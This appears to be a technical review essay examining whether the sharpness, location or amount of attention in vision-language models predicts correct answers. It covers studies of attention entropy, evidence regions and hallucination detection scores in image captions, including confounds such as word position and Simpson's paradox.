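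An H_s of 0.321 corresponds to only 1.4 effective patches, which requires at least 90% of the image attention to fall on a single patch. A dog would normally fill many patches, so the model may not have been looking closely at the dog when it got the answer wrong. The bright patch might lie on the collar, but it might also be an attention sink, and neither H_s nor C_k can distinguish the two. This is an inference from the published number, and it assumes that H_s was not divided by its maximum. The study's cut-off of 4.5 for scattered attention supports that assumption, because a normalized H_s could not exceed 1.

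Mann and colleagues also report that the model gave "No" a probability of only 54.6%, so a user who saw that number would have had some warning. The example still counts against the rule "trust low entropy", whatever the bright patch contained. It is weaker evidence that a model can attend to the right object and still answer wrongly.

In the second case, LLaVA was asked to count the baseball players in an image with three of them. It answered "Four" with 92% probability, while its attention formed three separate areas. Mann and colleagues conclude that the model identified the three players correctly and then converted them into the wrong number. But they report only the number of areas, so one area could be an attention sink, or two could lie on the same player.

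C_k is also an awkward measure of focus for this case. Three areas give a C_k of 2, which counts as less focused than a C_k of 0, so a user who trusted only single-focus maps would have been right to distrust this answer. For counting questions, a more sensible test would compare the number of attention areas with the true number of objects. Even if a match predicted correct answers, the correlation between C_k and correctness could be zero, because the best C_k would differ from image to image.

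*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar failure in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model had to count the altered elements in images that contradicted familiar facts, such as animals with three legs. Heatmaps from the final layer highlighted the relevant details even though the model miscounted them. The paper proposes that memorised knowledge overrode the visual information. These heatmaps are more convincing evidence than a count of areas that attention can fall on the right details when the answer is wrong, but examples cannot show how often this happens.

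### Missing base rates

To estimate how common such cases are, Mann and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers that LLaVA gave to POPE questions. In about 15% of them, the map had low entropy and a single compact area on the relevant object. They also report that attention was scattered (H_s above 4.5, or more than 90 effective patches) in about 22% of correct answers. Most of these answers were to questions about the scene as a whole, such as "Is this a rainy day?"

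These percentages do not show whether a focused map is a good sign. For that, one also needs to know how many correct answers had focused maps. Suppose LLaVA answers 1,000 questions with the 67.6% accuracy listed in the study. It gets 676 right and 324 wrong, and 15% of the wrong answers, or 49, have an ideal map. The value of an ideal map then depends entirely on the missing number:

| Correct answers with an ideal map (assumed) | Chance that an answer with an ideal map is correct |
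|---|---|
| 5% (34 answers) | 41% |
| 15% (101 answers) | 68% |
| 40% (270 answers) | 85% |

An ideal map would be a warning in the first case, uninformative in the second, and a useful reason for trust in the third. The 22% figure has the same problem because there is no matching figure for scattered attention among wrong answers. The two percentages probably describe different sets of questions, since "Is this a rainy day?" cannot come from POPE, which asks only about objects.

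### What a pooled correlation can hide

Mann and colleagues suggest that the two patterns explain the near-zero correlation with H_s, because attention and correctness are related in opposite directions for different types of question. If they are right, someone who knows the question type could learn something from the map, which is in tension with their broader conclusion that attention sharpness is indistinguishable from noise.

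The pooled correlation between focus and correctness can be zero even when the two are positively correlated within every type of question. The pooled covariance, which determines the sign of the correlation, is the sum of the average covariance within types and the covariance between the types' averages. If the second is negative, it can cancel the first.

Suppose half of the questions are yes/no questions, answered correctly 90% of the time, with an average H_s of 5. The other half are counting questions, answered correctly 30% of the time, with an average H_s of 4. Within each type, H_s has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.4 with correctness. The covariances within the two types are −0.12 and −0.18, which average −0.15. But the yes/no questions are above the overall average by 0.3 in accuracy and 0.5 in H_s, and the counting questions are below it by the same amounts.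 This difference between the types adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the covariance across all questions is about zero, despite a fairly strong relationship within each type.

Part of this arrangement is known to exist, since Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 87.4% on POPE and 28.8% on counting. The other part, a higher entropy for yes/no questions, is plausible given an experiment by Fan, Luo and colleagues in *Tinted Frames* (2026). They put about 10,000 questions about photographs to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice form, keeping the required visual information the same. In the yes/no and multiple-choice forms, attention was more scattered and a larger share went to sinks. They traced attention through all layers with attention rollout, so their entropy values are not directly comparable with H_s. But their results show that the form of a question can change the shape of a map even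 when the relevant part of the image stays the same.

Pooling different models can create the same problem. Their accuracies differ, and so does the highest H_s they can reach.

The POPE results do not mix models or question types, and they are still at chance. This makes them the study's best evidence against the assumption for questions about whether an object is present. However, focused maps could still be a good sign when the object is present and a bad sign when it is absent, since a correct "No" may require attention to the whole image. Analyzing these two halves of POPE separately would settle this. The study has no separate correlations for counting or spatial relations.

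*Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) shows that the value of an attention signal can depend on the task. The study tested three newer models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. It measured how much attention went to the image, not how concentrated that attention was. On HallusionBench, which uses altered images to provoke errors, all three models gave the image less attention during reasoning that led to incorrect answers, by at least half a standard deviation. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with diagrams and other images, attention to the image was higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones early in the reasoning and lower later, so the differences cancelled over the reasoning as a whole.

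Raghu and Pandev also tried a practical rule that first accepted answers whose wording the model had produced with little uncertainty, then rejected the 5% of these with the least attention to the image. They relaxed the first criterion slightly to keep the share of accepted answers at 90%. On expert-level science questions from MMMU_Pro, the rule lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.9 percentage points for GLM and 0.7 for the smaller Qwen model. On MathVista, it raised the error rate by 1.2 to 1.9 points for all three models. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the signal would look worthless, although it helps on one of them. It is unknown whether the shape of the attention map behaves the same way.

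### The unspecified layer

H_s has a separate value for every layer, but Mann and colleagues report the main correlation as a single number and do not state whether it comes from one layer or an average of several. They write in an appendix that they recorded attention where each model combines visual and textual information, such as the late layers of LLaVA. Other analyses in the same papers use all layers.

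The choice of layer could matter a great deal. In LLaVA, H_s drops by about 2.5 at layer 2, which divides the effective number of patches by 12, and rises by about 1.0 at the last layer, which multiplies it by 2.7. Maps from these two layers can therefore look very different for the same answer, and finding no relationship for one does not rule out a relationship for the other.

Two other results partly address this concern. Mann and colleagues plot attention entropy across all layers on POPE and, alongside the plot, report correlations with reliability below 0.10 in every model family, but they don't say which layers these correlations cover. The 11-feature classifier also used entropy from individual layers, but 11 features cannot include a separate entropy value for each of LLaVA's 32 layers.

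### A study that found the expected relationship

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, reached the opposite conclusion about shape. They calculated the entropy of attention over the image tokens for the last generated token, averaged it over a range of layers, and grouped the answers by the result. Accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% as entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8, which they call a strong negative correlation. They do not name the model or dataset for this analysis, but neighbouring analyses use Qwen2.5-VL-3B on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. That model's overall accuracy of 72.8% on TextVQA would fit the range reported here.

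The conflict with the Reliability Probe study is smaller than the wording suggests. Average accuracy can decline smoothly from group to group while the correlation across individual answers is very weak, because each group still contains many correct and many incorrect answers. If accuracy falls steadily and the answers' entropy values are spread evenly between 5.1 and 6.8, the correlation between entropy and correctness is only about −0.07, and the AUROC about 0.54. If most answers lie near the middle of that range, the correlation is weaker still. Even in the most favourable case, with half of the answers at each end, it would be about −0.12.

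The evenly spread case is slightly outside the interval that Mann and colleagues found for H_s, which ended at −0.047. The remaining difference could come from the model, the layers or the questions, but neither study includes the comparison needed to tell which. The questions could matter because reading a sign in a photograph usually depends on one small area, so a tight focus should help more there than with counting or spatial relations.

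Ge and colleagues also found that entropy rises with the complexity of the image, measured by the density of edges and the variety of colours. They infer that complex images scatter the model's attention and that this scattering causes errors. The correlation alone cannot establish that scattering causes the errors, because a cluttered photograph may be harder to read for other reasons and scatter attention as a side effect. The cause doesn't matter to a user who only wants a warning sign, but if entropy merely reflects clutter, the heatmap adds little to what the user can already see in the photograph.

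### Other definitions and newer models

A null result for H_s and C_k doesn't cover every way to define concentration. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) proposes detecting hallucinations with an entropy over whole objects instead of patches. If attention is spread evenly over a dog that fills 40 patches, H_s is 3.7, but an entropy over objects would be 0 because all the attention is on one object. The entropy over objects arguably better matches what people mean by a focused map.

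The three models in the Reliability Probe study are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that attention might be more closely tied to correctness in larger or differently trained models. Their two papers report the same correlations from the same data, so the second is not a replication of the first.

No one appears to have independently replicated the H_s and C_k correlations on newer models. The analysis by Ge and colleagues comes closest, but it uses different layers and probably covers only one dataset. Fan and colleagues used a newer model to study how the form of a question affects attention, and Raghu and Pandev studied the amount of attention in even newer models. Neither study tested whether answers with more concentrated maps are more often correct.

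## Annotated-region studies: does looking at the right place predict a correct answer?

Spatial entropy and cluster count describe only the shape of an attention map. People who look at heatmaps also judge where the bright areas are, and most would distrust an answer about a dog if the bright area were on the sofa. Several studies test whether attention in the right place predicts a correct answer, using images on which annotators have marked the evidence region, the part of the image needed for the answer.

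The results so far are mixed. When the model had to find one region and read or recognise something in it, attention favoured that region whether the answer was right or wrong. But in a study of picture puzzles, attention to the correct option correlated with correct answers at 0.34, far above the pooled correlations Mann and colleagues found for the shape of the map.

### Finding the region and getting the answer right

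In most of these studies, annotators draw a box around the evidence. The researchers add up the attention inside the box and correct for the box's size. They then compare attention inside and outside the box for correct and incorrect answers.

Comparing attention inside and outside the evidence region shows whether the model finds the region, but we also need to compare correct and incorrect answers to see whether finding it predicts success. Suppose that patches in the evidence region get three times as much attention as other patches, whether the model is right or wrong. The model finds the evidence well, but its attention does not help anyone spot the errors. If the ratio is three for right answers and one and a half for wrong ones, attention does help distinguish them. The model attends to the evidence even when it is wrong in both cases, so this finding alone does not refute the attention-confidence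 assumption.

The procedure does not suit questions about absent objects or about the scene as a whole, because they have no distinct region to mark.

### Reading text in photographs

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison on TextVQA, where each question has a box around the text that contains the answer. They chose this dataset partly because a model can hardly guess the words on a sign from the rest of the picture. They started from relative attention, which divides the attention for the question by the attention under a general instruction, and defined the attention ratio as

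R = (relative attention inside the answer box) / (average relative attention inside all boxes of the same size).

If the answer box has a total attention of 12 and the average box of that size has 6, R is 2. An R of 1 means the answer box gets the same attention as the average box. Because attention is never negative, at most half of all boxes can reach twice the average, and at most a fifth can reach five times the average (Markov's inequality). An R of 2 therefore guarantees only that the answer box is in the top half.

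The average ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers of all four models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5). Attention to the answer box was similarly strong whether the model answered correctly or not. LLaVA-1.5 got about 47% of the questions right, so neither its correct nor its incorrect group was small.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models got answers wrong, even when they found the text, because they could not make out small details. In one example, BLIP-2 answered "ama" when the text was "moma", so it had apparently found the right word but misread it. To test this explanation, they gave each model an enlarged crop of the answer box along with the full image.

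| Answer box as share of image | Questions | LLaVA-1.5, image only | LLaVA-1.5, with crop | BLIP-2, image only | BLIP-2, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 773 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 12.1% | 55.8% |
| 0.5% to 5% | 2,411 | 47.7% | 65.4% | 19.6% | 52.0% |
| 5% or more | 1,186 | 50.7% | 57.0% | 36.3% | 45.7% |

The crop helped most when the text was small. It both enlarges the text and reveals where it is, so this experiment cannot show whether the models had failed to find the text or had found it but couldn't make it out. But the attention ratios suggest that the models had usually found the place already, which makes resolution the more likely problem. A user who saw a bright spot on the sign could rule out that the model had missed the sign, but not that the text was too small for it to read.

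Box size also complicates the comparison between right and wrong answers. Even if a box covering 5% of the image held all the attention, its attention ratio would be only about 20, because the average box of that size holds about a twentieth of the attention. For a box covering 0.5%, the limit is about 200. Models are also wrong most often on questions with small boxes. The accuracies in the table imply that questions with boxes covering 5% or more of the image made up 43% of BLIP-2's correct answers but only 22% of its wrong ones.

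The wrong answers include a larger share of small boxes, which could hide a real relationship between the ratio and correctness. Even if correct answers had higher ratios than wrong ones among boxes of the same size, this imbalance could cancel the difference in the overall average. The imbalance is much smaller for LLaVA-1.5, so it is less likely to explain the result there. Comparing right and wrong answers within each size group would show whether such a relationship exists.

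### Evidence regions in VisualCoT

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, reached a similar conclusion on a broader set of questions. They used VisualCoT, a dataset with human-annotated evidence regions. For each layer, they compared attention on evidence patches with attention on all other patches, separately for correct and incorrect answers. In several model families, the deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

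Liu and colleagues illustrate this pattern, which they call "seeing but not believing", with three kinds of error: refusing to answer although the evidence is visible, making something up, and getting the answer partly right. In each example, the attention map averaged over the later layers highlights the annotated region. In one, the model connects the word "logitech" with "nano receiver", which the image does not support. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two terms often appear together in the training data and that this association overrode the evidence in the image.

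The finding is good evidence that the model locates the relevant part of the image in many of the cases it gets wrong. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because it compares evidence patches with other patches only within wrong answers. Correct answers could show an even larger difference. The average can also hide variation among the wrong answers. If the model gives the evidence four times as much attention as the background in 60% of wrong answers and equal attention in the other 40%, the average is 2.8 times. A careful reader of heatmaps might catch the errors in that 40%.

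Liu and colleagues also report an AUROC, but it measures how well each layer's attention locates the evidence, not how well it predicts a correct answer. For each image, they label every patch that overlaps the annotated region as evidence and calculate the chance that a random evidence patch gets more attention than a random other patch. They average this over images and later use the top 10% of layers to highlight the evidence in the image. About 100 annotated examples are enough to choose these layers.

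| | Localisation AUROC | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Patches of one image | Answers to many questions |
| What counts as positive | The patch overlaps the evidence region | The answer is correct |
| Meaning of 0.8 | An evidence patch outranks another patch 80% of the time | A correct answer outranks an incorrect one 80% of the time |

A model could have a localisation AUROC of 0.8 on every image, including those it gets wrong. Using this score to predict correctness would then give an AUROC of 0.5, because every answer would have the same score.

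A high localisation AUROC does not even guarantee a heatmap that looks right. Suppose 20 of 576 patches are evidence and one attention sink outside the evidence scores higher than any of them. The sink is only one of the 556 other patches, so it lowers the AUROC by less than 0.002, yet it may be the only thing a person notices on the map. Liu and colleagues found isolated bright patches outside the evidence in their raw maps and filtered them out before using the maps.

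### Later checks

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate a short series of vectors between the question and the answer instead of writing out their reasoning. The paper divides the answer's attention to an annotated region by its attention to background areas of the same size, so a ratio of 1 means no preference for the region.

Xiao and colleagues' own training method, ReaLVR, rewards these intermediate vectors when they preserve the relevant visual content. The value reached about 2 in ReaLVR's middle layers, compared with about 1.6 for Monet and at most 1.3 for LVR, both earlier methods. But the curves for ReaLVR's correct and incorrect answers were similar. They conclude that looking at the right region cannot by itself explain correctness.

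The three methods rank in the same order on accuracy. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best version of each averaged 63.7% (ReaLVR), 62.2% (Monet) and 60.4% (LVR) over five benchmarks. Better-aimed attention may therefore go with higher accuracy across models, although it does not separate right from wrong answers within one model. Three methods are too few to establish this, and they also differ in ways other than where they attend. Xiao and colleagues report the result for individual answers only for the model they had trained to use the evidence, and that training may have removed some of the answers with badly aimed attention that would otherwise have made attention informative.

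Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, examined 300 examples for each of four models: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They compared attention to the object in the question when the model correctly answered "Yes" and when it wrongly answered "No". The object is in the picture in both cases, so the comparison avoids a problem with Mann and colleagues' POPE correlations, which are hard to interpret because they mix present and absent objects.

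When a model wrongly answers "Yes", the object in question is absent from the image, so Zhou and colleagues measured attention to things that often appear with that object. If a model wrongly answers that an image contains a fork, for example, its attention may be on the plate. The map would then be focused on a real and plausible object even though the answer is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found no rule for correcting answers from attention that held across models and types of decision, and they left attention out of the system they built for deciding when to correct an answer. Attention may still differ between correct and incorrect answers in one model, even if that difference disappears or reverses in another. Some of the comparisons may also include few errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they skipped a different POPE experiment because the model had given only two wrong "Yes" answers.

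### Attention to the correct option in picture puzzles

The best evidence that attention predicts correct answers comes from Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*. Their benchmark contains eight types of computer-drawn puzzle, such as mental rotation and paper folding, with four or six answer options. The options are part of the image, so each has its own region. While the model wrote out its reasoning, they measured the share of the last layer's image attention, averaged over heads, that went to each option.

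Across 200 puzzles, attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly. The 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.46, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With relative attention, the correlation rose to 0.41. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.74.

| Average share of attention | 87 correct answers | 113 incorrect answers |
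|---|---|---|
| To the correct option | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| To the option the model chose | 0.24 | 0.18 |

A user does not know which option is correct, so they cannot use the first row. But the second row suggests a usable signal, since the model gave its chosen option more attention when that option was correct. In correct answers, the other options received only 0.16 on average, while in incorrect answers the chosen option and the correct option received almost the same amount. The model may have rated those two about equally likely, in which case its attention might add little to its stated probabilities.

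Sinha and colleagues describe attention to the correct option as necessary but not sufficient for success. Their numbers support only the claim that it is not sufficient. The standard deviations of this attention were 0.08 for correct answers and 0.07 for incorrect ones, so the two groups overlap a good deal. If both are normally distributed, about a fifth of the correct answers had less attention on the correct option than the average wrong answer did.

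The same overlap means that many wrong answers were well aimed. Suppose one counts an answer as well aimed if the correct option gets more than 0.20 of the attention:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.20 on the correct option | 60 | 38 | 61% |
| 0.20 or less | 27 | 75 | 26% |

These counts are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations. An answer is more than twice as likely to be correct when the model attends to the right region, but even then almost four in ten answers are wrong. The correlation is therefore real, and it is consistent with the examples in "seeing but not believing".

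However, some of the published figures are inconsistent. Sinha and colleagues report 35.7% accuracy for the quarter of items with the most attention to the correct option. That is below the 43.5% for the whole sample, although a correlation of 0.34 should put that quarter at around 66%. The 43.5% is also surprising, because reading attention weights requires an open model, and no open model in their main results averaged more than 30% on the full benchmark. These discrepancies are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact size of the correlation, though they do not show that it is wrong.

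Differences between puzzle types may have inflated the correlation too. With six options instead of four, each option tends to get less attention, and guessing succeeds less often. Pooling the two formats would therefore create a positive correlation even if attention were unrelated to correctness within each format. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the correct option received more attention than the other options in the same puzzle when the model answered correctly, but not when it answered incorrectly.

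Sinha and colleagues also measured the attention from words in the written reasoning that refer to part of the image, such as "option A" or "shape". On average, only 18% of this attention went to the part the word referred to, or 21% with relative attention. So even where attention is associated with correct answers, most of it may fall outside the relevant part of the image.

### Attention to the right image among several

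In *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used attention as a measure of understanding. They were concerned about models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. In one example, a model shown several pictures answers a counting question correctly, but its reasoning is wrong and its attention is on the wrong picture.

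The researchers collected 1,065 questions, each with 2 to 20 images, only one of which contains the answer. For each image, they averaged the attention weights from the text to that image's tokens, so that large images had no automatic advantage. They defined attention accuracy as the share of questions for which the image with the highest average in the last layers was the one containing the answer. They calculated it only for questions the model had answered correctly.

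| | Attention accuracy, easy | Attention accuracy, hard | Answer accuracy, easy | Answer accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99.6% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 78.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 96.0% | 72.8% | 87.9% | 74.6% |

The models usually attend to the right image when they answer correctly, but testing whether attention predicts correctness requires the same measurement for wrong answers. InternVL2 answered about 394 of the 528 hard questions correctly and attended to the right image in about 287 of those cases (72.8%). If the rate were the same for its 134 wrong answers, knowing which image it attended to would not help predict whether an answer was correct. If the rate for wrong answers were only 30%, an answer would have an 88% chance of being correct when the model attended to the right image, compared with 75% overall.

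InternVL2's result also suggests that using attention as a warning sign would mean rejecting many correct answers. In more than a quarter of its correct answers to hard questions, the model's attention was on the wrong image. Wang and colleagues would object that these answers are not really good ones, because the model did not understand the image. That may be true, and it could matter if the model will face harder questions later, but the answers are still correct.

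The percentages are also somewhat inflated, since Wang and colleagues tried several ways of combining the last layers and kept the highest value for each model, though they say the differences between methods were marginal. Choosing the right image among several is a much coarser test than finding a region within one image, and a model could pass it while attending to an irrelevant corner of the right image.

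### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Averaging over items can't by itself explain why the picture puzzles gave a different result. A correlation of 0.34 would require a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers. With more than 2,000 correct and 2,000 incorrect answers from LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, the uncertainty in each average is about 0.04 standard deviations, so a difference of that size would have been obvious on a graph unless something else, such as box size, was hiding it. A correlation of 0.05 could still look like "similarly strong" attention.

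The type of task is a more promising explanation. To read a sign, the model has to find it and then decipher the letters. If finding the sign is easy and deciphering it is hard, the model will usually attend to the right place even when its answer is wrong. The large benefit of cropping in TextVQA fits this explanation. When the hard part is choosing the right region from several, more errors should coincide with attention to the wrong place.

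In the puzzles, choosing an answer also means choosing a region. A model that has settled on option B and is writing about it will probably attend to B, so its attention may follow the decision instead of causing it. Sinha and colleagues averaged attention over all the reasoning, including any part written after the model had chosen. Zhang and colleagues measured attention at the start of the answer, before the model had written any of it. Their comparison covered all layers, so this difference in timing is a more likely explanation for the different results than the puzzle study's use of the last layer.

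Errors can also come from outside the image, and a heatmap over the image would not show them. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added speech to videos, with the speech naming an object that was not shown. The picture stayed the same, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on questions about what was visible fell from 76.7% to 63.8%. Chen and Ghadiyaram also examine attention to this misleading speech in correct and incorrect answers, but the model should ignore the speech, so this analysis does not test whether attention to the visual evidence predicts a correct answer.

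None of these studies changed the type of task while keeping the model, the layers and the measure of attention the same, so the task-type explanation remains a hypothesis. TextVQA could test this, because many of its photographs contain several pieces of text. Some wrong answers copy a different sign in the same picture, while others, like "ama" for "moma", misread the right one. If the hypothesis is correct, attention to the answer box should be low when the model copies the wrong sign and normal when it misreads the right one. A heatmap could then help catch the first kind of error, even if average attention to the box is similar for wrong and correct answers.

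## Caption studies: does attention to the image reveal invented objects?

Attention weights have been most useful for detecting errors in image captions, where the task is to tell which mentioned objects are really in the picture. The published scores rank a real object above an invented one in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. This is much stronger than the near-zero correlation Mann and colleagues found for whole answers.

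Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, and attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer. In some older models, a word's position in the caption separates real from invented objects about as well as attention to the image does. In newer models, attention works modestly better than position.

### Real and invented objects

The model describes an image, often in 90 tokens or more. Each object word counts as a separate case, so one caption can contain several correct cases and several errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-13B described a garage converted into a home office and dining area. The table and chairs at the start of the caption were real, but according to the labels, the sink, bowl, cup, bottle, spoon and TV near the end were not.

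The labels usually come from CHAIR, a procedure that compares the object words in a caption with human annotations of the image. It matches words regardless of context, which causes some errors. If a caption describes an empty park as a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as an invented object. It also treats the colour orange as a fruit, so Chen and colleagues excluded that word.

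Most object words in captions name something that is in the image. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the share that were invented ranged from 15% for Gemma-4-E4B to 26% for InstructBLIP-7B. A detector that never flagged a word would be 74% to 85% accurate on this sample but catch no errors, so AUROC is more informative than accuracy. Some results below instead use AUPRC, which measures the share of flagged words that are invented, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of invented words.

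### Attention to the image

The starting point for this research is a score by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. For each head, they add up the attention weights from the object word to all image tokens. They then average the result over the heads of each layer and add up layers 5 to 18:

SVAR = (1/H) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i α_i(l, h),

where H is the number of heads per layer, l the layer, h the head and i the image token. SVAR stands for summed visual attention ratio. If the image receives 20% of the attention in each of the 14 layers, SVAR is 2.8. It measures only the amount of attention.

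Jiang and colleagues chose these layers because the model seemed to add visual information to object words there. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 photographs, which produced 4,397 words for real objects and 1,842 for invented ones. SVAR was higher on average for the real objects and separated them from the invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.74. They attribute the difference to the model drawing too little information from the image when it invents an object.

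### Attention to the caption so far

If a model isn't using the image, it may be relying on what it has already written. Having mentioned a table and cups, for example, it may add a bottle because these things often appear together. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measured this reliance with the Prelim Attention Score (PAS), the share of attention from an object word to the earlier words of the caption:

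PAS = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j α_j(h),

where j runs over the caption tokens before the object word. They use the first layer by default. A high PAS is a warning sign, whereas a high SVAR is a good sign. Both measure amount, since all of a word's attention has to be divided among the image, the instruction, the caption so far and a special token at the start of the sequence.

PAS reached an AUROC of 0.842 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs from COCO, the collection Jiang and colleagues also used, and averaged 0.850 across three models and two datasets. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the underlying idea without attention weights by replacing the image with a set of other images and measuring how much the model's score for the object word changed. Invented words depended less on the actual image, and the best version of this test had an average AUROC of 0.822. This is good evidence that models often invent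 objects from the text alone, but not that PAS measures this tendency well.

PAS also depends on word position by design, because later words have more caption tokens before them. Suppose a model has 576 image tokens and 40 other input tokens, and spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. PAS would be 9/625, or 1.4%, at the 10th caption token and 89/705, or 12.6%, at the 90th, although the model treats both words the same. The image's share of attention would fall from 92% to 82%, which would lower SVAR too. Real attention is far from even, but there is a clear risk that both scores partly reflect a word's position in the caption.

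### Scores that include shape

Two later scores also consider how concentrated the attention is. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* first divides the image into categories such as dog, grass and sky, using a separate segmentation model. If p_c is the share of image attention that falls on category c and C is the number of categories, the entropy is

SAE = −(1/log C) Σ_c p_c log p_c.

SAE is 0 when all the attention is on one category and 1 when every category has an equal share. The detection score multiplies its complement by M, the total attention to the image:

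R = M × (1 − SAE).

R therefore depends on both how much attention the image gets and how concentrated that attention is. In two hypothetical cases, the image gets 20% of the attention. For the word "dog", 80% of that goes to the dog, 15% to the grass and 5% to the sky, so SAE is 0.56 and R is 0.088. For "frisbee", which is not in the picture, the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, so SAE is 0.98 and R is 0.003. Here R is correctly lower for the invented object. But if the model generates "frisbee" while attending mainly to the dog, "frisbee" could get the same R as "dog", because R doesn't measure whether the attended category matches the word.

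On LLaVA-1.5-7B, R had an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.749 for the strongest baseline, Jiang and colleagues' attention ratio (SVAR). On the 13B version, R had 0.757 and SVAR 0.747. These gains are small and can't be confidently credited to shape, because R also uses different layers from SVAR (11 to 22 in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and there is no separate AUROC for SAE without M.

The other score is the Attention Dispersion Score (ADS) from Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*. They argue that SVAR can miss an invented object when weak attention to many unrelated patches adds up to a large total. ADS is calculated in each layer as follows:

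1. Average the attention map over all heads and keep the brightest 10% of patches.
2. Join the patches that touch, even diagonally, and discard very small groups as likely sinks.
3. Add up the attention in the remaining groups to get m.
4. Calculate the entropy of the attention outside the brightest 10%, divided by the logarithm of the number of patches, to get Ĥ.
5. Multiply: ADS = (1 − m) × Ĥ.

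A high ADS means scattered attention. If compact groups hold 60% of the attention and Ĥ is 0.90, ADS is 0.36. If they hold only 20% and Ĥ is 0.95, it is 0.76. ADS mainly measures how attention is spread over the image, but if m comes from weights that have not been rescaled to the image, as the formula suggests, it also depends on how much attention the image receives. Discarding small groups can also remove attention to a real object, since a spoon may cover only a patch or two.

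Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the ADS values from all layers. Its F1 score was 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.73 for both InternVL-2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. F1 depends on the threshold and on how common invented words are in the test set, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs of the other scores.

| Score | What it measures | Result on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the original paper |
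|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Amount of attention to the image | AUROC 0.74 |
| PAS | Amount of attention to the caption so far | AUROC 0.842 |
| R, based on SAE | Amount and shape | AUROC 0.766 |
| ADS | Mainly shape | F1 0.77, after training |

None of the four scores measures location in the sense of the annotated-region studies.

### Word position and Simpson's paradox

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to these results. It found that, in captions LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs, attention to the image fell as a caption went on, for both real and invented objects. Invented objects also tended to appear later, so their average attention would be lower even if attention had nothing to do with whether an object is real.

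When Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position, the relationship reversed. At most positions, invented objects received as much attention as real ones or more. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group. The following invented numbers show how it can happen:

| | Real words | Their mean attention | Invented words | Their mean attention |
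|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the caption | 90 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Late in the caption | 40 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.12 |
| All words | 130 | 0.24 | 70 | 0.15 |

Words for invented objects have slightly more image attention than words for real ones, both early and late in the caption. Overall, they have much less, because late words get little attention and 60 of the 70 words for invented objects are late, compared with 40 of the 130 for real ones. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that low attention is a sign of an invented object.

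If every word had exactly its group's mean attention, treating high attention as a sign that an object is real would give an AUROC of 0.59. Treating early words as real and late words as invented would give 0.77. In this example, attention looks useful only because it contains information about position, which is a better predictor on its own.

Zohrabi and colleagues averaged the attention to the 20 patches that received the most, whereas SVAR sums the attention to all patches. Both measures use layers 5 to 18, but they can differ when the top 20 patches include attention sinks. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that SVAR would also reverse at a fixed position.

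### Repeated objects

A second problem is that captions often mention the same object several times. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. The words for real objects therefore include more repeats, which come with less attention to the image.

This can explain the reversal. Suppose the 40 late real words in the example are 20 first mentions with an attention of 0.12 and 20 repeats with 0.08, for an average of 0.10. If all 60 late invented words are first mentions with an attention of 0.12, real and invented objects get the same attention once the repeats are removed.

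Zohrabi and colleagues similarly found that, among first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and invented objects largely disappeared. This suggests that attention averaged over heads and layers indicates little about whether an object is real once position and repetition are taken into account. The reversal is therefore not evidence that high attention causes errors or is itself a warning sign.

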